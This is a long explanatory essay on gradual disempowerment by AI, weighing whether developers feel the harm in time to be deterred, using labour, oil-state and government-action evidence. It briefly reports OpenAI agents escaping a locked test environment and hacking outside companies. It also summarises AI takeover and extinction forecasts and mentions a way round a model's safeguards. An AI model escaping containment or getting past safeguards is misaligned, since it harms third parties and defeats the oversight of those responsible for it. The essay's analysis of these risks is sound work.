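# The order in which people lose power to AI, and whether developers lose theirs too late to be deterred

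## What are gradual disempowerment and the shared-fate argument?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) presents the idea as an alternative to the usual picture of AI risk, in which a powerful system suddenly turns on its makers.

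One reason for optimism about AI is the shared-fate argument, which is that developers will avoid building a catastrophic AI model because the catastrophe would harm them too. Developers here are the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The shared-fate argument fits gradual disempowerment poorly because it applies most naturally to a disaster that would strike everyone at once. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and the people who build AI may be among the last affected. Whether their own stake in the outcome restrains them therefore depends on when it would reach them.

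### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, a word AI researchers more often use for whether an AI system does what people intend. People maintain it partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but much of it is unintended. Companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. This unintended part may matter more than the deliberate part, and it is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

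In the US economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money by producing things and then steer production by spending it. A customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone pays for her work. Earlier machines didn't break this link between work and spending, because they needed people to direct them. The calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate and why. If AI systems can do both better and more cheaply, money stops going mainly to workers, and production stops following what workers want. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human judgment in its purchasing and investment decisions loses ground to a firm that hands those decisions to faster AI systems.

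States depend on people for revenue, administration and force. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others bring the government down. Political scientists have long studied "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources, and whose rulers therefore need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a government that relies on taxes from AI profits. Such a government could also automate its police and surveillance.

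Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always spread through people, so a belief system that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit weakens once AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material.

The state can regulate the market, and public opinion can discipline the state, but influence also runs the other way. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which can win them friendlier rules and more profit. Remedies can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can eat, but they now depend on the government's payments. The government no longer needs their taxes, so they have lost their economic hold over it.

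None of this requires a hostile AI. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control of society's direction. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they add that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so, and that the loss of control could become effectively irreversible. People could dispute their thesis, particularly whether the owners of AI would lose control along with everyone else.

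### Rich without influence

The loss comes in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less control. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Their artists use modern tools and digital media to make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In the economy, relative disempowerment would look like a boom. People might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what to build, and strong growth figures would hide the change. In the paper's simplified model, wages even rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

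In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. This could happen through ordinary bidding, if AI-run businesses can pay more than people can for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities would then gradually become unaffordable, even as the economy produced more than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at this stage to "cattle in an industrial farm", which are fed only as long as it is profitable.

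A rich person can experience relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment, because influence, the ability to change what a company, market or state does, is different from wealth or comfort. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. A duke could keep his house and most of his income but lose his influence over the country. Some people would consider this a serious personal loss. Others would hardly notice, and would feel harmed only when something threatened their money, safety or lives.

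### The shared-fate argument

To illustrate the argument, suppose the head of Google DeepMind tells the directors of Alphabet, its parent company, that a rival is about to train a decisive model. If DeepMind goes ahead with its own, it has an even chance of winning the race. There is a one-in-four chance that the model escapes and does enormous damage before anyone shuts it down, and a one-in-four chance that it kills everyone. Surely the directors would refuse, whatever the rival did, because no financial gain would make up for risking their own lives.

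Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The harm would reach the developers themselves.
2. They foresee it early enough to act.
3. They can avoid it by acting differently.
4. They care about it enough to pay the price of acting.

If all four hold, developers will steer away from catastrophe without anyone forcing them to. If any is false, that conclusion does not follow, though developers might still hold back for other reasons, such as conscience or the law.

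Few people in the industry state the whole argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close when he argued that people who realise a system is unsafe will not build it (Fortune, 2023). A more personal version appeals to family. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became a father in February 2025, and many people told him, "I think you'll make better decisions for humanity as a whole" (Smith, 2025). Altman's answer gives the idea little support, because he said he had really wanted to get it right before and still did. In 2026 he described his top priority more bluntly, telling a podcaster, "My highest order bit is to not destroy the world with AI" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer...*).

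Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can avoid the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk from AI depends on what its builders and the societies governing them choose to do, rather than on fixed odds. Those choices include whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points to the essay's pledge that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though Amodei believes it can be.

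OpenAI's chief scientist makes the clearest statement about foresight. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, but he does not think they will be enough, so he also wants mandatory safety standards and international coordination.

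A real case also supports the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. So a developer can stop, at least for a while, when the trouble is sudden and plainly its own doing, but gradual disempowerment might never produce such an incident.

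History gives some evidence against the shared-fate argument even for sudden catastrophes. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why anyone would build something that kills everyone, when "if everyone dies, they die too". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that inventors harm themselves fairly often. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

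Unlike Midgley, many AI developers have not persuaded themselves that there is no danger. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Both were still building AI when they gave those figures. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many such people accept the danger in the abstract without expecting it to happen to them, and that working among colleagues who discuss such numbers has made them less alarmed. They acknowledge that this is a guess. A simpler possible explanation is that many insiders do not think stopping would save them if others continued.

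There is good evidence for this simpler explanation. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 which stated that no lab can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". In testimony published on openparliament.ca, David Krueger, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI chief executives are "a few years away from building something they are scared of". He said they want someone to defuse the race but generally do not believe that anyone can. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, said in 2025 that he had held back until he concluded that it was "happening whether I do it or not", a belief that can lead someone to keep building even if they dread the outcome.

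Musk went further and questioned how much he would care about surviving. Even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." A few prominent figures do not regard human extinction as clearly bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems took over and killed everyone, since other species have given way to successors before. These views are probably rare among the people who run AI companies, and the shared-fate argument can still hold if a few people are exceptions, as long as they are not in charge.

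A more common complication is that developers share in the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He wants AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and feels the urgency personally, but he also calls for slower progress in the same essay. A personal stake like his gives reasons both to speed up and to slow down, and the benefits might well arrive before the harm does.

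### Three dates

Almost everyone quoted above has a fast disaster in mind. Pachocki is a partial exception, since he also worries that power will concentrate among a few people with large computers and that unchecked progress will leave humans behind. When the danger is gradual, how far shared fate can deter developers depends on the order of three dates.

Three dates matter here. One is when workers, citizens and rival firms lose power, meaning influence over what companies, markets and states do. Another is when the intervention window closes, after which people can no longer change the course of AI development without sacrificing more than they would accept. A third is when developers suffer harm to their wealth, safety or lives. Each is actually a period, and may differ between countries, but treating them as points makes the possible orders easy to compare. In the table, "others" means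 workers, citizens and rival firms.

| Timeline, from earlier to later | Effect on the shared-fate argument |
|---|---|
| Developers suffer → others lose power → window closes | Helps: developers feel the harm in time, and others can still press them to act |
| Developers suffer → window closes → others lose power | Helps, for the same reasons |
| Others lose power → developers suffer → window closes | Helps, but nearly everything rests on the developers |
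| Others lose power → window closes → developers suffer | Hurts most: those harmed early cannot act, and those who could act feel nothing in time |
| Window closes → others lose power → developers suffer | Hurts: the last chance passes before anyone has felt much |
| Window closes → developers suffer → others lose power | Hurts: developers suffer early, but still too late to change course |

The argument is stronger if developers suffer while they can still stop the process, but later harm does not refute it outright. In a sudden takeover, too, the people who launched the system would suffer only after losing the chance to stop it. The imagined directors of Alphabet refuse because they predict the harm. Such a prediction may be enough when the harm would follow the decision within days or months. If the gap were many years, developers would have to act on a distant forecast, and they would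 have time to sell their shares or leave before the harm arrived. Working out how much such a forecast would still deter them takes some calculation.

The dates at which different groups lose power also affect one another. A strike works while a company needs its workers, and a protest works while a government needs its citizens to cooperate. As each group loses its influence, fewer people can change the course of AI development, so early losses among workers and citizens probably shorten the time left to change it.

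Developers could lose influence before they suffer any harm, as the duke did. If a company handed most of its decisions to AI systems to keep up with rivals doing the same, its executives might be unable to change course while they were still extremely rich. By the time they had a selfish reason to stop, they would no longer have the power to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that gives rough dates for a sequence of this kind. Critch sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and goes extinct as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. Insiders with money and warning would presumably be more likely than most people to be among those survivors.

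## Do workers, citizens and rival firms lose power first?

By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to find office work, but little evidence that workers, citizens or rival firms had lost power. Income and power don't always go together. A duke can lose his influence and still keep his house, while a nurse on low pay may still be able to close a hospital ward by striking.

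### Workers

Workers have power because they can quit or strike, as long as employers would struggle to replace them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants governments to respond to AI by maintaining full employment, partly because tight job markets "give workers options".

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe labour as most people's main source of power. One of their examples is Silicon Valley, where companies offered programmers stock options, free meals and even laundry because good programmers could easily leave for a competitor. Staff at AI companies may eventually lose this kind of leverage too.

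Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people from the bottom of companies upwards, which they call pyramid replacement. A large office-based company has many junior employees and few senior ones. Every year some people win promotion and others leave, so the company has to keep hiring at the bottom. It gives new recruits its simplest tasks, which are also the easiest for AI to take over. A company can therefore shrink without firing anyone, just by hiring fewer recruits. Drago and Laine describe six stages:

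1. Companies hire fewer people for entry-level jobs.
2. Entry-level hiring stops, and hiring for the next level up shrinks quickly.
3. Entry-level jobs disappear, in some companies through layoffs during a recession or after a bad quarter, and AI begins to affect management.
4. AI does almost all the work in the company.
5. Only the top executives remain, and they direct large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.
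6. In a small number of companies, the board replaces the executives as well.

Competition also drives this process, since an AI system might do a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, high prices or cautious managers could slow it, and that some industries will resist much longer than others. They also say the final stage is their most speculative.

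The first stage mostly hurts job applicants, who cannot strike because no one has hired them. Existing staff may hardly notice the change. By the fourth stage, a strike by the few remaining employees would disrupt little and come too late to prevent the earlier stages.

### What the employment figures show

The most detailed evidence on the first stage comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate the tasks involved.

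Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall in the exposed occupations at 19%, relative to what employment would have been had it kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

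The gap came from weaker hiring, not from young people in the most exposed occupations leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all ages. This is roughly what the first stage of Drago and Laine's prediction would look like, which they published a few months before the first version of the payroll study.

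Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on requests to its model, Claude, to study how people use AI in different occupations. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people handed whole tasks to Claude. Where people used it more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible explanation is that AI is better at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which makes up much of what a new graduate has to offer, than at knowledge that people pick up through years of practice.

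AI may not have caused the whole gap. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees shrinks that difference to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well shrinks it to about 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education would hide part of its effect.

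There are other reasons for caution. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. It presents the results as early descriptive signs rather than proof that AI is responsible. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts in favour of an AI effect.

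Several other studies also find that workers are struggling to get jobs rather than to keep them. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, Kaymak (2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are not losing jobs faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones. Irwin and Brown report an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would suggest. The researchers who made the estimate warn that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

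AI is unlikely to be the main reason finding work has become harder overall. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find in *Aggregate or Structural?* that the chance of finding a job has fallen most for workers who are strongly attached to the labour market and whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. But that group is small, and less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023.

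Some evidence points the other way. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

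In a US Census Bureau survey covering the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). This doesn't rule out a problem for young applicants, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a manager may not count an unadvertised vacancy as a change in employment. The disagreement with Fairlie and Wu is harder to explain, because they studied almost the same group of people.

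The evidence on layoffs and pay is similarly mixed. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found about 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, but only about 1,200 in October 2026. Companies may also attribute layoffs to AI because that looks better than admitting to weak sales.

Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, estimate in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth declined by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The effect was larger for low earners, while top earners saw no significant change. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with employers adjusting hiring but not base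 pay.

If Edlich and Slok are right, their result may be the closest thing to a measured loss of bargaining power, because it would mean that workers kept their jobs but could no longer get the same raises. The rest of the evidence has little direct bearing on power. Experienced workers might even gain leverage for a while, since companies that stop training juniors will eventually have fewer people to promote. That advantage would last only until AI could do the senior jobs too.

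### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because AI can already handle many customer questions. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since the company's figures began in 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

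Before ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with other office work. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing, which makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation. Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers in these countries who moved to other jobs went into technical support, software and similar roles that typically paid more. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

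In the Philippines, by contrast, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, employment grew. Contact centres and other business services companies there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The lower target still requires growth of about 4% a year, close to what the industry achieved in 2025, so the original target may simply have been too ambitious.

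Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes other business services, and an industry can shrink worldwide while one country gains a larger share of it. AI may even help a country gain that share. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. A call-centre worker in Ohio could then lose her job, and with it her power to strike, because AI had made a worker in Manila more productive. The worker in Manila would have more leverage than before, at least until AI could handle the calls alone.

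### Citizens

Citizens have power while governments need their taxes and their support. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, compare a government funded by AI companies to a rentier state. They add that a government funded by income tax collects more when people earn more, so it benefits from providing schools, roads and honest courts.

Governments also need people to fight. *The Intelligence Curse* retells an argument that bronze weapons concentrated power because bronze was scarce, which let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power spread. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to concentrate power again by making it easier for a government to detect and defeat an uprising.

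Their main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with more varied economies. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil. That study compared countries before and after a discovery. This is better evidence than comparing countries with oil to those without, because a badly run country may fail to develop other industries and end up dependent on oil, in which case bad government would have caused the dependence rather than resulted from it.

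The same study limits the comparison, because countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the damage. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with capable officials and little corruption. It is still one, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine treat Norway as a rare exception, but the countries where developers build most of the leading models don't all resemble a poor autocracy that has just found oil. The United States, for instance, has had elections and independent courts for much longer than Norway has had oil.

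Political scientists disagree about whether oil money leads rulers to buy their citizens' loyalty or to ignore them, and there are clear examples of both. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor.

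Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend money on their people when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine accept that this explains Oman, but they doubt that AI-rich rulers would have as much to fear. Oman shows that oil wealth need not leave people poor, but it is also a good example of relative disempowerment, because Omanis gained clinics and schools under Sultan Qaboos without gaining the power to replace him.

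Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money to see whether the same thing is happening with AI. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They think the curse will have taken hold if taxes from AI companies and their customers reach shares like these. This is a useful warning sign but a poor test of lost power, because it would wrongly count Norway's citizens as having lost theirs.

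No government is close to funding itself from taxes on AI. While employment keeps growing, as it has in the ADP sample, governments still depend on taxing people's wages. Politicians also still have reasons to respond to workers whose jobs are threatened. In the US, members of both parties have backed a bill to keep call-centre jobs in the country, and the communications regulator has proposed measures with the same aim. These proposals may not help, but officials who no longer needed voters would have little reason to make them. So the loss of citizens' power is still a prediction. Whether citizens could still force a change of course after losing much of their economic importance is a separate question.

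AI could in some ways be worse than oil. An oil state still needs some workers and soldiers, and it has a reason to build other industries before the oil runs out. Advanced AI and robots might remove the need for people in the economy, the army and the civil service at the same time, and there is no fixed stock of AI to use up. But for now, oil states are more useful for predicting what governments might do if they stopped needing people than for predicting when that would happen.

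### Rival firms

Companies have power because customers can choose them over competitors and because they can attract skilled staff. This gives small firms a chance against much richer ones. Investors pay high prices for stakes in start-ups because money alone cannot easily buy talent, which is rare, hard to recognise and sometimes not for sale. Drago and Laine think AI could end the advantage that talent gives small firms. If companies can run thousands of copies of an excellent AI researcher, the one with the most computing power may win, and investors might finance hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for human founders.

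Developers could gain at other companies' expense in two ways. They could charge high prices for AI that every business needs and can't get elsewhere. Or they could use their models to enter other companies' markets, so that a legal publisher or a design firm would compete with its own AI supplier. Drago and Laine expect developers to try both.

Developers could charge high prices only if competition among them were weak. If several companies sell similar models, customers can switch, and more of the benefit goes to the businesses that use AI than to the ones that make it. AI tools also make it easier to start a company at present, because a small team can do work that used to need many employees. Some firms would do well even in Drago and Laine's scenario, because AI companies would need the land, energy and factories they own. A café chain might fail because its customers have no wages,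 while its landlord grows richer. Rival firms are therefore unlikely to lose power all at once.

The fall in software companies' shares in 2026 is weak evidence that AI developers were already taking over other markets. A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years and how much they will pay for those earnings, so it can fall sharply before any customer has left, or for reasons unrelated to AI. It is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can keep its customers, prices and political contacts while its shareholders lose money. Better evidence would be customers cancelling software contracts to use a developer's product instead, or software companies having to accept worse terms from the developers that supply them.

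In the Census Bureau survey, the information sector was the only one where fewer than 92% of businesses reported no change in employment from AI. This sector includes software publishers as well as film and telecoms companies. So AI is affecting it more than other sectors, but the figure doesn't separate businesses that added jobs from those that cut them.

Developers, meanwhile, have gained customers. In September 2023, 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did. The figure was about 18% when the question covered AI use in any part of the business. Some customers hope to replace paid work with AI. TP, a large call-centre company, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. Such companies pay part of what they save on wages to their AI suppliers.

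Developers also gained unusual political access early. On the first full day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Developers also lobby governments and spend money on elections, but this spending is better evidence of effort than of success. A company may lobby hardest when it expects to lose, and higher revenue increases its influence only if it can use the money to get the decisions it wants.

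### How firm the order is

Some young workers and call-centre staff have probably lost income or opportunities to AI while developers have grown. The evidence that these workers have been hurt financially first is moderate. No one has established the stronger claim that workers, citizens and rival firms lose influence before developers suffer. That claim rests mainly on the incentives that Drago and Laine describe and on the comparison with oil, which suggest how power might shift more clearly than when.

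Drago and Laine's pyramid describes companies, and society as a whole may not lose power from the bottom up. They expect AI to affect office workers before manual workers such as builders and cleaners, because robots are further behind. Many office workers have degrees, savings and experience dealing with officials, so the people affected early may be better placed than most to make politicians listen. If they object while employers and governments still need them, visible job losses could lead to political pressure on developers before the intervention window closes.

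But a slow fall in hiring makes that less likely. A factory closure gives thousands of people the same grievance on the same day, while a graduate who can't find a job may blame the economy, the university or herself. Companies could go through Drago and Laine's first two stages without provoking a strike. The case that workers lose power first would be much stronger if a large company used AI to keep running through a long strike and its staff returned on the employer's terms.

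## When would AI developers lose influence, and to whom?

Developers don't have to be the last to lose influence. In February 2026, the US government began taking decisions away from one of the leading developers, while nearly all US businesses were still telling the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment. Developers could also lose influence to competitors, to their own AI systems or to a few of their own leaders, and insiders would not all lose it at the same time.

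### Governments

The dispute began over a contract to supply Anthropic's model, Claude, to the US Department of Defense. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted those restrictions lifted, and Anthropic refused. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and from work that other contractors do for it. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

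Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and permanently blocked the designation. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that ruled for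 the executive.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers too. Once customers are using a model, its developer influences what they do with it mainly through the model's refusals. The majority treated this influence as a security risk. Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and during a military operation abroad the Pentagon was unsure whether Claude would work as needed. If the ruling stands, a government can exclude a developer for keeping some control over its product.

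On June 2, Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality at scale. Lawfare describes this as the first time the US had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

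Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government how to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said it had seen this method find only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prompted the directive by raising concerns with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes with it.

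Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. Both models were back in general use on July 1. By then the directive had probably affected a competitor as well. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme had become voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published its rules by mid-October.

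A government can evidently take influence from a developer overnight, though Anthropic lost fairly little in June. For 19 days it could not decide who used two of its models, but it kept selling its older ones, and the directive did not stop it from training new ones. Anthropic also agreed in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

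These early losses don't give developers the incentive that the shared-fate argument requires. In June the apparent concern was a safety flaw, but in February the government acted against Anthropic for limiting what its customers could do with AI. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work about a day later, according to the Center for American Progress. Executives elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the best way to keep their influence is to agree with the government, whether or not this makes AI safer.

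Government control could also help some developers against others. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. So even if governments gain influence over the industry, a developer with good political contacts may not lose influence.

### Competitors and cheap open models

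Developers can also lose influence because their customers find something nearly as good elsewhere. The cheapest alternative is often an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Publishing the weights means giving up control, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at particular chokepoints.

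In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Raschka took an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks, found the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score, and counted the days since. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

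These figures show no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real gap is larger.

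Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around the middle of 2027. This extrapolation is fragile because a single strong release on either side could change it, and Mozilla says the gap resets with every release cycle.

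Even a model that is several months behind may be good enough for most customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks, including coding, that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They describe a widespread worry that models could become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins. While the gap stays this small, the same competition makes the high prices that Drago and Laine fear less likely.

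A developer's trouble with a government can make this competition worse. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the June directive as a warning to customers abroad not to build their future on American AI. A bank in Frankfurt that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday night has a good reason to keep an open model ready, even if it is slightly worse. Governments can also act against open models, though according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

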